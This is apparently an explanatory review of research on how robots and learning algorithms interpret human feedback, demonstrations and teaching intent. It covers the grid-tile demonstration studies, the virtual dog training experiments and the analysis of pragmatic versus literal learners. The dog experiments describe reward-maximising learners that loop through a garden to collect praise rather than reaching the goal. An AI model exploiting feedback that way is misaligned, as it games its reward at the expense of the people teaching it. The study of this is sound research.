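In the live test, 148 new participants each taught one of the three learners. The table shows the average score over ten levels as a percentage of the highest possible, and the scores the same learners got from recorded messages from the earlier human pairs.

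| Learner | Recorded messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| Human | – | 44.3 |

The pragmatic learner beat the literal one by an estimated 7.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 12.9). The neural network and the literal learner did not differ reliably. Live teaching gave no significant advantage overall, but its benefit grew over the ten levels, as teachers responded to what their own learner had just done.

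Unlike the artificial learners, the human learners also saw their score after each level, so the pragmatic learner came close to human performance with less information. But the vocabulary it had to interpret was easy, because the researchers had chosen colours and shapes that people could name, and every order referred to a corner of the screen.

### An order or a general rule?

Sumers and colleagues' method must give each message one label before it can identify the features the message refers to, but some messages fit two labels. Suppose the owner says "use the soft cloth" while the robot is cleaning the oak table. If this is an order, it refers to all the features of wiping this table with that cloth, including the wood and the cleaner. If it is a rule, it refers only to the soft cloth, so the robot will also use the soft cloth on a burnt pan. She may well mean something in between, such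 as "use the soft cloth on wood".

Words like "always" and "never" usually mark a rule, but people often leave them out, and then the situation may be a better guide. If the robot is holding a scouring pad over the table, "use the soft cloth" is at least an order for this job. If the speaker is showing the robot around on its first day, the same words are more likely to be a rule. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks for a shorter answer may mean only this answer or all later ones too.

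Goals are hard to classify too. *RLHF-Blender* suggests that a partly specified goal state could count as descriptive feedback, but "I want the table dry by six" is also an order to dry it. A description can also be an evaluation. Sumers and colleagues treat "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" as descriptive because it names a feature, but an owner who says it when they find the robot there is also criticizing what it just did.

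A learner could keep both readings and let later feedback decide between them. It could also ask.

### Learners that ask about particular features

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that asks questions when demonstrations are ambiguous. In its example, a person shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She always keeps the cup upright, but her distance from a laptop varies. She may not care about the laptop, or she may have been too busy watching the cup.

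The researchers represent this by giving each feature its own β, which measures how carefully she attended to it:

P(τ | w, β) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁(τ) + β₂w₂φ₂(τ) + …)

Her demonstrations depend only on the product of β and w. They are therefore the same whether she ignored the laptop or the laptop doesn't matter, and a learner can't distinguish the two cases from more demonstrations of the same kind.

Their robot looks for features that vary more across demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. A language model first removes those unlikely to matter, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then says it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations with that in mind. When it learns from them, it uses a high β for the laptop and a low β for everything else. It does the reverse for the original demonstrations.

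Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm, and the researchers measured how much their new demonstrations improved the learned reward function on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, fell by 0.018 when it only asked for more demonstrations, and fell by 0.016 when it first showed what it would do.

These differences are small, and most of the gain seems to come from the weighting. Without it, the score fell by 0.017 even when the robot had named the feature. When the researchers applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. But the explanation did change how people taught. They concentrated on the feature the robot had named and worried less about the others, whereas people who had only watched its attempt often misjudged what it had failed to learn. After naming the feature, the robot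 could therefore reasonably interpret the next demonstration as being about the laptop, which it couldn't have assumed otherwise.

A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with comparisons, which take less physical effort. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person demonstrated well and discards its beliefs about those she neglected. It then shows her two trajectories that differ in a neglected feature and asks her to focus on that feature when choosing between them.

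In simulations, discarding the misleading beliefs improved the reward score by 13% over a standard method after five questions and by 11% after ten. In tests with twelve participants, discarding the misleading beliefs and naming the feature each improved the result significantly, and doing both improved it further. The robot in this study received the correct list of neglected features, so the results don't reflect mistakes it might make in finding them itself.

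Focusing on one feature also makes it harder for the robot to learn trade-offs between features. If the owner considers only the distance to the laptop, the robot can't learn from her answers how far she would let the cup tilt to keep it away from the laptop. In simulations with one neglected feature, the robot that named it did best after a few questions and then got worse. One participant said they weren't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not yet tested when to do so.

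The person can also explain her choice. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison, the large box is red and the small one is blue. The person always prefers the large box, but a reward model that scores red boxes higher also fits her choices perfectly. Adding "because it's larger" identifies size as the feature to reward.

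The method uses a language model to turn the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents trajectories. It then splits each trajectory into a part along this direction and a remainder, and trains the reward model to predict the choice from the first part. The stricter version also requires the remainders of the two trajectories to receive about the same reward, so colour can no longer account for the preference, even though it matched the person's choices every time.

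The researchers tested this with simulated cubes, training on two tasks and then swapping the colours. On the picking task, the reward model chose the correct trajectory 60% of the time without reasons and 82% of the time with them. When only a quarter of the comparisons came with a reason, it was correct 78% of the time. But a program generated both the choices and the reasons, and it always gave the true reason. Real users may offer vague reasons or none, and Hwang and colleagues suggest that a learner ask for a reason only when it expects the answer to help most.

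## Do people teach when they give feedback?

A pedagogic learner assumes that people choose their behaviour to inform it, and only experiments on people can show whether they do. The psychologist Mark Ho and his colleagues have run several of the main experiments, studying how people move when someone will learn from them and what people mean by praise and punishment.

### Crossing a grid of coloured tiles

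Someone cooking a chicken for dinner washes her hands and carries on. If a beginner is watching, she may make a point of washing them where he can see, so that he realises raw meat is a hazard. Ho, Littman and colleagues use this example in *Showing versus Doing* (2016) to introduce the difference between doing a task and showing someone how to do it.

In their main experiment, 58 online participants steered a circle across a small grid to a yellow goal worth 10 points. Safe tiles were worth 0 points and dangerous tiles were worth −2. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan could each be safe or dangerous, giving 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. After some practice, everyone played one round under each reward function, knowing which colours were safe.

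Half the participants played only for their own points. The other half earned points in the same way, but the researchers told them that a partner would watch their moves and apply the lessons to a different grid. The participant's bonus would include whatever the partner won.

This is the problem of the grass and the pavement with three kinds of grass, so a teacher should go out of her way to step on purple if it is safe. Ho and colleagues predicted this with a version of the teacher's equation from cooperative inference:

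P(τ | r) ∝ L(r | τ)^α

Here L is the probability that a literal learner assigns to the true reward function r after watching trajectory τ, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours informative trajectories. The model predicts that teachers will visit every safe colour, stay on coloured tiles when white ones are available, and go back and forth between safe colours. The showing group did more of all three.

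| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy, higher means more varied) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of tiles that were coloured, after reaching the first coloured one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

People who wander at random also visit more tiles, so the researchers tested whether ordinary goal pursuit, done less carefully, could explain the showing group's behaviour. Even when they let the amount of randomness vary, the goal-pursuit model fitted that group worse than the teaching model did. It fitted the doing group better than the teaching model did.

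In a simpler experiment, 59 people had to reach one of three goals. Two of the goals had one route that made the destination obvious early and another that left it in doubt for longer. People who were showing a partner where the reward was took the clearer route in 1.82 of 3 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people who were only collecting it. They did so even though arriving at the goal would have shown the partner the reward's location anyway. They also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

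Ho and colleagues fed the tile demonstrations to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which does not account for teaching. The algorithm still recovered the true reward weights more accurately from the showing group's demonstrations than from the doing group's. A literal learner can therefore benefit from teaching without modelling it. Milli and Dragan later used the same demonstrations to test what happens when a learner makes the wrong assumption about the person's intent.

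These participants gave up almost nothing to teach, however. An extra step over a safe tile took a moment and lost no points, and the two groups won about the same amount. An owner who has to walk across the house to show her robot a second cupboard gives up more time, so she may skip the detour.

The showing group also had instructions to teach and a financial reason to do it. The doing group had neither and wasn't told about an observer. Many real users fall between these groups, because they know in a general way that a machine may learn from them but are mainly trying to get something done. The experiment shows that people can teach through their actions without anyone telling them how, but it doesn't measure how often they would do so unasked.

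### What observers got from the demonstrations

Two follow-ups used the same 58 people's trajectories, so they extend the analysis but don't repeat the experiment on a new group of demonstrators. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, replaced the original model with one in which a teacher values both her points and the observer's progress. The value of each step is:

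points + κ · (observer's belief afterwards − observer's belief before)

The belief is L from the original model, and κ is how much the teacher cares about that belief. If κ is 0, she is just doing the task. The model tracks the observer's belief after every step, so it can explain why someone would cross the same boundary between two safe colours several times. Each crossing makes the observer a little surer.

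Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, fitted a model of this kind to each person. Allowing for teaching improved the fit by an average of 13.5 units (on the scale of a likelihood-ratio test) in the showing group and 3.5 in the doing group. The model's three additional parameters would improve the fit by about 3 even if nobody taught, so there was no sign of teaching in the doing group. The improvement varied widely within the showing group (standard deviation 8.8), and some of its members probably behaved much like people who had not been told about a partner.

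The 2018 paper also tested whether human observers learn more from showing. There were 464 demonstrations, eight from each of the 58 people. New participants each watched one of them and judged whether each colour was safe or dangerous, gaining or losing 5 cents per answer. The researchers told half of the observers that the demonstrator knew they were watching and was trying to show them the safe colours. They gave this instruction whether or not it was true, so some observers heard it about people who had only been playing for points.

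Demonstrations from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, and telling observers that they were watching a teacher multiplied the odds by about 1.14. These figures are odds ratios from a logistic regression, although the papers describe them as increases in accuracy. An observer who would otherwise be right 75% of the time would be right about 82% of the time with the first effect and about 77% with the second.

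So most of the benefit came from what the demonstrator did, as with the walker on the pavement. Knowing why she did it helped the observer much less, and this effect was only just statistically significant. In both cases, observers' confidence rose by 3 to 4 points out of 100.

*Communication in Action* adds an experiment in which demonstrating something could lose the player points. Players lost 1 point for each step and 10 for each red tile, while green tiles sometimes let them jump over a red one. A person could show an observer what green tiles were for by attempting a jump, at the risk of landing on red. Ho and colleagues report that the model that best predicted people's behaviour was one in which the demonstrator relies on the observer to work out what she was trying to do, even if the jump fails. This is some evidence that people teach even when they lose points by it, though these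 participants, too, were working on a task about showing.

### Praise as an incentive, praise as a signal

A two-year-old uses the toilet and his parents give him a sweet. He might conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get sweets, or that it is the right thing to do, since his parents are pleased. Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019), ask which conclusion people have in mind when they give rewards. A learner that drew the first conclusion would treat praise as a reward to maximise, while one that drew the second would treat it as a label for the correct action. These are two of the four meanings of "good" that researchers have built into learners.

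The two are equivalent for a single action, so the researchers built a task with several steps to separate them. A virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a nine-tile grid, and its house is at the top right. A path runs up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of. The correct route is therefore up, up, right, right. After each step, the participant responds on a scale from an uncomfortable shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), doing nothing (0) and praise (0.5) to a few treats (1).

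Now take a teacher who praises every correct step, scolds every wrong one and gives treats when the dog reaches the house. If the dog goes straight home, it collects 0.5 three times and then 1, for a total of 2.5. But it could also turn off the path just before the house, walk down through the garden and come back to where it started. On this circuit it makes three correct steps along the path, two wrong ones in the garden, and a correct one out of the garden again:

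4 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = +1

A dog that wants as much reward as possible should walk the circuit before going home, and if the day never ends, it should never go home. Ho and colleagues call this pattern a positive reward cycle. A dog that takes praise to mean "that was the right step" has no reason to walk the circuit, and it learns the route home from the same feedback.

The teacher could easily remove the loop. If she shocked the dog instead of scolding it, the circuit would be worth 4 × 0.5 − 2 × 1 = 0. She could also stop praising steps along the path and reward the dog only for entering the house. We would expect people who think of rewards as incentives to make a change like these, at least once they see the dog going in circles.

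### Most people create the loop

*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, published by Ho, Littman and colleagues in 2015, reported the two experiments that began this research. The 2019 paper reanalysed them. In one experiment, 39 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, rated 24 different dogs. Each dog took one step, and together the steps covered every possible move on the grid. The six steps of the circuit received an average rating of +1.20.

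To check whether participants thought two scoldings would outweigh four words of praise for a dog, the researchers asked whether a dog would rather have both or nothing, and 35 of the 39 chose both. Judging by participants' own answers to questions like this, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would find worth walking.

Another possibility was that people treat shocks and biscuits as incentives but words as messages. A further 80 participants used either a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, or a purely verbal one. About as many people created a loop with the physical scale (36 of 40) as with the verbal one (35 of 40).

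Rating 24 separate dogs is an unusual way to train a dog, and it hides the circuit because nobody sees a dog walk all the way round. In the other experiment from 2015, 37 people trained a single dog over eight game days. The dog was scripted to improve until it was perfect, then walk the circuit on the last day. The circuit still earned +0.67 on average, and 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total.

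However, the praise faded when Ho and colleagues ran a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days. The circuit earned only +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. The correct steps along the path still earned about 0.43 each, roughly half what they had at the start. A teacher who thought in terms of incentives might also phase out rewards once a dog knew its route, so this experiment is weaker evidence for communication than the others. The decline does fit MacGlashan and colleagues' finding that people rate an action against what they have come to expect of the learner.

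### What people did when the learner exploited them

The most informative experiments used learners that responded to the feedback. In three studies of 180 participants each, every participant trained one of six learning algorithms over ten game days. Four algorithms tried to maximise reward, and two treated each piece of feedback as evidence about which action was correct. A day ended when the learner reached its destination or after ten steps, which was just enough to walk one circuit and then reach the destination. The learner was a dog in two studies and a four-year-old boy in the third, where participants had to guide him to the bathroom without letting him walk mud onto a white carpet.

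Participants taught all six algorithms to keep mostly to the path, but only the two that treated feedback as a signal learned to finish the task reliably. The reward maximisers stayed on the path to collect more praise. The better maximisers tended to be harder to train, because the weaker ones sometimes settled on the right route before discovering that a detour earned more reward.

In all three studies, people did not reduce the rewards for intermediate steps any faster for learners that exploited them than for learners that didn't. In one study, participants gave slightly more reward to the algorithms that planned ahead, which were best able to exploit it. The task was teachable, since a simulated teacher eventually trained all six algorithms by punishing steps into the garden or backwards along the path and rewarding only arrival at the house.

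These results are strong evidence against treating people's ratings as rewards to add up, at least when a task has several steps and the learner can return to an earlier one. They are less direct evidence about what people intend. Someone who leaves a loop in place may intend their feedback as a message, or may not have worked out what the learner is doing. Ho and colleagues note that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. Their participants had at most 100 steps to notice the problem and weren't told how the dog learned. A professional dog trainer, or an owner who has lived with the same robot for a year, might do better.

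The researchers also accept that the two uses can mix. A biscuit works as a signal of approval partly because dogs like biscuits, and it would be strange to use a shock to mean "correct". They conclude that people don't use feedback purely as an incentive.

If praise is a message, its meaning is still uncertain. The algorithms that learned successfully treated praise as a label for correct actions, but it shrank as the dog improved, which such a label shouldn't do. In the eight-day experiment, people also rewarded steps near the house more than earlier ones, although all of them were correct. That looks more like an estimate of value or progress. The virtual dog results rule out one of the four meanings of "good" and don't clearly favour any of the other three.

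The experiments also complicate the pedagogic view, in which a teacher adapts to her particular learner. The dog trainers kept sending the same signals to a learner that kept misreading them. They seem to have been teaching an imagined pupil who understands praise as another person would. People do adjust in some settings. In the collecting game of Sumers and colleagues, teachers changed their mix of descriptions and evaluations as their learners improved, but those teachers could explain themselves in words, and their pupils understood them. A designer can't count on people to work out how an unfamiliar learner interprets feedback and adapt to it, so it is safer to build a learner that interprets praise the way people already mean it.

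### Teachers who score the same mistake differently

People mean different things by their feedback, which makes it harder to interpret. When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people who had rated a dog's single steps, 15 praised correct steps and punished wrong ones. Another 16 praised the dog whenever it was on the path, even when it was walking away from the house. The remaining 8 fell into smaller groups.

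Neither of the researchers' hypotheses had predicted the second pattern. Of the 16 people who showed it, 11 had mentioned the house when describing what the dog was supposed to learn, so it wasn't a simple misunderstanding. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first and the rest later. A learner that takes each "good" as a label for the correct action would get contradictory labels from these people, because they praise steps in both directions. A reward maximiser would do even worse, because it could keep earning praise, with no risk of a scolding, by walking back and forth between two path tiles.

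*When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found similar variety with a physical robot. In a laboratory, 36 participants watched the robot play the card game Set. Each card has a number, a shape, a colour and a fill, and three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The robot had to find the only set among twelve cards, and the participant scored each attempt from 1 to 10. The researchers explained that the robot wouldn't change during the session but that the scores would help it learn later.

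An unsuccessful attempt can be nearly right in two ways. The robot may have picked some of the cards in the solution, or its three cards may satisfy the rules on some of the features. The scripted robot sometimes improved in only one of these ways. On one board, it went from none of the right cards to one and then two, while its choices broke the rules on all four features every time. A teacher would see steady progress there by counting right cards, but not by counting features that satisfied the rules.

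Everybody gave partial credit, but for different things. Georgiou and colleagues used a linear regression to predict each person's scores from the two counts. Both counts were significant predictors for 20 people, only the card count for 9, and only the feature count for 7. The regressions explained 84% of the variation in an average participant's scores, so most people applied their own rule consistently.

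The researchers then used each person's rule to score moves on 10 million simulated boards and trained a separate neural network on each set of scores. Each board had eight cards, which allow 56 choices of three, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time. The networks found the set on 63% of new boards on average, with results ranging from 3.2% to 100%. All of this variation came from how people scored moves, since the game and the learning method were the same.

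People who knew machine learning, AI or the game did not train significantly better networks, though with 36 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison also depends on the network, because some kinds of partial credit may have been harder for it to predict. Checking whether three cards satisfy the rules requires only those cards, while counting how many are right requires solving the whole board.

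Every participant knew the robot would eventually learn from their scores. No comparison group thought they were only marking its performance, so the study can't show whether this knowledge changed anyone's ratings. It does show that wanting to help the robot learn doesn't determine what a 4 out of 10 means. A robot could have estimated what a participant meant by a score from a few dozen of that person's ratings, as the regressions did, but only because the researchers had already worked out which two things people were likely to take into account.

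## What a wrong assumption about intent costs

Some people give feedback to teach, while others just do the task, and a learner often can't tell which. Whatever a designer assumes will therefore be wrong for some users. Milli and Dragan asked whether it is worse to treat a teacher as a literal person, who is just doing the task, or to treat a literal person as a teacher. They proved that a literal learner paired with a teacher always does at least as well as a pedagogic learner, which assumes it is being taught, paired with a literal person. They concluded that the literal assumption is safer.

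### The payoff ranking

The proof covers any game in which the person and the learner share one payoff, such as the total reward they earn or the accuracy of the learner's inference. Call the literal person H₀, the teacher H₁, the literal learner R₀ and the pedagogic learner R₁. U(H, R) is the payoff when person H meets learner R. Milli and Dragan make one assumption about each player:

- The learner makes a best response. No learner does better with the literal person than R₀, and none does better with the teacher than R₁.
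- The person makes an improving response. When the learner is literal, the teacher does at least as well as the literal person would. She can teach badly, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse.

The four possible pairs then have a fixed order:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The ranking starts with the teacher and the pedagogic learner, and each step down replaces one player. Replacing the pedagogic learner R₁ with the literal learner R₀ can't raise the payoff, because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. Next, replacing the teacher with a literal person can't raise it, because teaching helps a literal learner or at least does no harm. Replacing R₀ with R₁ then can't raise it either, because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. The same argument works further up the recursion, such as with a teacher who adapts to the pedagogic learner.

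We can check the ranking using the example of the walker who crosses by grass or pavement. Milli and Dragan give no payoffs for this example, but we can calculate some from the probabilities worked out earlier. Both learners would make the same guess about the grass, so we need a payoff that also depends on their confidence. We use the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the truth. A perfect score is 0, and a learner that stays at 50% scores −0.693.

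Take the literal person and the pedagogic learner, with both reward functions equally likely. Half the time the grass is forbidden. She takes the pavement, and the learner gives the truth a probability of 4/5. A quarter of the time the grass is allowed and she happens to take the pavement, so the learner gives the truth only 1/5. In the remaining quarter she walks on the grass and the learner is certain. The expected score is:

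½ ln(4/5) + ¼ ln(1/5) + ¼ ln(1) = −0.514

The other pairs work the same way.

| | Literal learner | Pedagogic learner |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | −0.340 | −0.313 |
| Literal person | −0.477 | −0.514 |

The order is the one that Milli and Dragan predict.

### Choosing a learner before meeting the person

The 0.174 difference between the two mismatched pairs overstates the risk of assuming a pedagogic person rather than a literal one, because the pairs contain different people. Of that difference, 0.137 is the benefit of having a teacher instead of a literal person. Installing a literal learner doesn't provide that benefit, because the designer chooses the table's column (the learner) but not its row (the person).

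The useful comparison is therefore between two learners facing the same person. If she teaches, the literal learner scores 0.027 less than the pedagogic one. If she doesn't, the pedagogic learner scores 0.037 less than the literal one. These losses are called regrets. When the probability that she teaches is p, the pedagogic learner does better on average if:

p × 0.027 > (1 − p) × 0.037

This requires p to be above about 57%. So for this walk, the literal learner is slightly better for a designer who thinks teaching is as likely as not, but that may not hold elsewhere. The proof guarantees that a pedagogic learner with a literal person gets the lowest of the four payoffs, so a designer who cares only about avoiding the worst case should choose the literal learner. One who cares about average performance needs to know both regrets and estimate how many people teach.

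With that estimate, the designer could build a learner that allows for both kinds of person. If half of all walkers teach, someone who is free to use the grass takes the pavement 3/8 of the time. A learner that uses this rate should assign a 73% probability to grass being forbidden when it sees her on the pavement, compared with 67% for the literal learner and 80% for the pedagogic one. Its average score is −0.403, compared with −0.409 for the literal learner and −0.413 for the pedagogic one. The gain is tiny here because the three probabilities are close.

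### What happened with real teachers

Milli and Dragan then tested both learners on Ho and colleagues' demonstrations from the grid of coloured tiles, where half the participants were teaching a partner. Given a demonstration, each learner picked the most probable of the eight reward functions. The pedagogic learner should have had an advantage, because it used Ho and colleagues' model of a teacher, with settings they had chosen to match these same demonstrations.

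The pedagogic learner was less accurate than the literal one when people were only collecting points. It was also slightly less accurate when people were teaching, though this difference was not statistically significant. The two mismatched pairs differed significantly in accuracy, in the direction the proof predicts.

The result with teachers matters more to a designer than the theorem does, because it compares two learners learning from the same people. If the pedagogic learner does no better even with teachers, a designer has no reason to use it, however common teaching is.

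The pedagogic learner did outperform the literal one when Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a similar advantage with simulated teachers and learners. On a combined measure of inferring and reaching the goal, a pedagogic pair scored 1 and a literal pair scored 0.82. Pedagogic learning therefore works when teachers follow the learner's model of them, and its problems with real teachers come from how they differ from that model.

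Milli and Dragan suspected that some participants asked to teach had behaved literally. The literal model better described 89.7% of the people who were only collecting points, but the teaching model better described just 70.0% of the people asked to teach. Milli and Dragan simulated two ways a group could mix the two kinds of behaviour.

In one version, 70% of the simulated people followed the teaching model and the rest followed the literal model. The pedagogic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, and the literal learner's barely changed. In the other version, each person switched between the two models from step to step, following the teaching model with probability α. An α of 0.5 best fitted the group asked to teach, and when everyone had that value, the pedagogic learner was 97% accurate. When each simulated person instead had the α that best fitted one real participant, the pedagogic learner's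 accuracy fell to 90% again. It therefore lost more accuracy when people differed from one another than when they all mixed the two models in the same proportion.

The mixtures also fitted the real demonstrations far better than either pure model, even with α at 0.01 or 0.99. This suggests that each pure model gave almost no probability to some of the steps people took, so adding a little of the other model improved the fit greatly.

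Mixed intent doesn't fully explain why the literal learner did better, because at 90% the pedagogic learner would still have beaten it. Real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan could not identify, and the literal learner was less affected by them. Milli and Dragan consider this a stronger reason to prefer the literal learner than its tolerance of mixed intent.

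The result comes from one small grid where an extra step taken to teach carried almost no penalty. It also counts only correct guesses, so it would not show an improvement in confidence like the one in the grass example. Knowing someone's intent can help an observer who has a better understanding of people. In the follow-up by Ho and colleagues, human observers judged the tiles slightly more accurately when told they were watching a teacher.

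### Better predictions, worse inferences

Milli and Dragan found that building a mixture into the pedagogic learner made it no more accurate with the real teachers, even if the mixture describes people better. They point out that a model can get better at predicting what people do while getting worse at inferring what they want.

The proof uses nine made-up observations, which we can turn into cleaning jobs. In each job, an owner is either in a hurry or being careful, and uses spray, a damp cloth or wood cleaner. The robot has a record of the jobs, including the motive behind each one, and two models of how motives lead to choices.

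| | Spray | Damp cloth | Wood cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded jobs, in a hurry | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Recorded jobs, careful | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Model A, in a hurry | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model A, careful | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model B, in a hurry | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model B, careful | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model A matches the recorded frequencies exactly and makes the nine choices four times as probable as model B does. But under both models, spray always means that the owner was in a hurry and wood cleaner always means that she was careful, so only the damp cloth leaves her motive uncertain. If a robot starts out 50% sure that she was careful and then sees the cloth, it stays at 50% with model A and rises to 67% with model B. She was careful in two of the three cloth jobs, so model B gives her true motives a higher probability overall (0.148 against 0.125).

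Bayes' rule shows where model A's advantage went:

log P(behaviour | goal) + log P(goal) = log P(goal | behaviour) + log P(behaviour)

The left side is the model's success at predicting behaviour, plus a term that doesn't depend on the model. On the right, only P(goal | behaviour) matters for inferring the goal. Model A did better on the other term, P(behaviour), because it correctly predicted that wood cleaner would be used often. A model of the tile demonstrations could likewise improve by predicting how much people wander, without getting better at inferring which colours are safe.

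The example depends on a bad starting belief. Careful jobs were twice as common as hurried ones in the record, and a robot that started at 67% instead of 50% would infer the motives better with model A. If both the model and the starting belief were exactly right, no other learner could have a better log score on average. Designers have neither a perfect model nor a perfect starting belief, so they should test a model of people on the inferences it produces as well as on its predictions.

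Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly to the inferences, but note that this is harder to compute because each update has to take every possible reward function into account. Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a model of the person. In one of their tests, a simulated robot arm gestured towards where an object should go but never picked it up. A policy trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

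The network did not need to classify a gesture as teaching or as a very poor attempt at the task. But it learned from 1,280 tasks with known rewards, and programs produced all the behaviour. With misleading demonstrations, in which the arm circled the wrong spot, cutting the training tasks to 80 lowered the result from 78% to 50%.

### The case for a responsive robot

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the concern that pedagogic learners are more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people. They reply that a pedagogic robot also responds more strongly to what a person does, which gives her more control over the outcome even if the robot's model of her is inaccurate. They did not test this with human participants or calculate what happens when a literal person works with their pedagogic robot. Their block-building game is simple enough for us to calculate that.

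As before, the person and the robot each place one block. The low shape needs both blocks at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. They earn 2 points if both blocks are right and 0 if only one is. A literal robot that initially gives the low shape a probability below 1/3 always finishes the tall shape, while the pedagogic robot treats the position of the person's block as a request for one of the two shapes.

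Now suppose the person always picks one of the best actions for her goal but isn't teaching. If she wants the low shape, she places her block at the side. The pedagogic robot does the same, and they earn 2 points. With the literal robot, they earn 0. If she wants the tall shape, she places her block in either position at random. The literal robot completes the shape every time. The pedagogic robot gets it wrong whenever she chooses the side, so they earn 1 point on average.

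Let b be the robot's starting belief in the low shape, and suppose it matches how often people want that shape. If b is below 1/3, the literal robot loses 2b points on average by misreading a teacher, and the pedagogic robot loses 1 − 3b points by misreading a literal person.

| Share who want the low shape | Literal robot's loss with a teacher | Pedagogic robot's loss with a literal person | Pedagogic robot is better if teaching is likelier than |
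|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 78% |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.97 | 98% |

Milli and Dragan's ranking holds in every row, but which robot is better depends on how many people want the low shape. When about a third of people want it, the pedagogic robot is better even if few of them teach. When almost nobody wants it, the pedagogic robot is worse because it keeps mistaking ordinary building for a request for that shape.

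These figures assume that the robot's starting belief is accurate. So does the proof, because a learner with a wrong starting belief isn't making a best response. Suppose the robot gives the low shape a probability of 10% but half of its users want it. With people who never teach, the literal robot earns 1 point on average and the pedagogic robot earns 1.5. The best argument for Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's position is that being responsive helps most when the robot is confidently wrong about what people want, and can then help even if nobody is teaching.

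The calculation still favors the pedagogic robot in one way, because the robot has to assume that teachers act reliably on very small advantages to reach its conclusions from a low starting belief. Real people don't act that reliably. It is also unclear whether people would use the control the robot offers. Someone who wants the tall shape could learn to put her block on top after the robot has misunderstood her once or twice. But the people who trained virtual dogs mostly kept sending the same signals to learners that misread them.

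### Wrong about her options

A learner can be right about a person's intent but wrong about which options she considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts because its flashy packaging made it the only one she noticed. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, bigger bag next to it will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

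They simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds, where a robot had to infer how much a person minded lava and long walks. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned, on average, than a robot that knew the person's real options. A negative number means the mistake happened to help.

| Could she choose the best route? | The robot's mistake about her options | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
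| Yes | Leaves some out | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds some | −0.04 |
| Yes | Leaves some out and adds others | −0.001 |
| No, but the robot thinks she could | Adds some | 0.23 |
| No, but the robot thinks she could | Leaves some out and adds others | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The large average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of them 24.7 points. In one example, a person had only two routes, both bad, and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about her other route and assumed she had several better ones. Of the routes it considered, hers was the longest and had the most lava, so it inferred that she preferred long routes through lava.

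Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, since the person's choice is then less likely to be the worst option in it. This protects against the disasters but not against the peanut error, which came from assuming too many options. In another of their simulations, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the robot lost 0.67 points by assuming that she had considered others too.

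A learner that is wrong about which options a person considered can make a larger error if it also expects to be taught. If the walker hasn't noticed that she could cross the grass, seeing her on the pavement is no evidence about whether grass is forbidden, and the learner should stay at 50%. A literal learner that assumes she noticed moves to 67%. A pedagogic learner moves to 80%, because it also assumes that a teacher would probably have crossed the grass if it were allowed.

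### How much error can a learner tolerate?

Most reward learners also assume that people are roughly rational. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in simulations that a wrong assumption about a person's rationality did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one of their examples, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to see a better one farther away. A learner that uses the Boltzmann model infers that the distant reward can't be much better.

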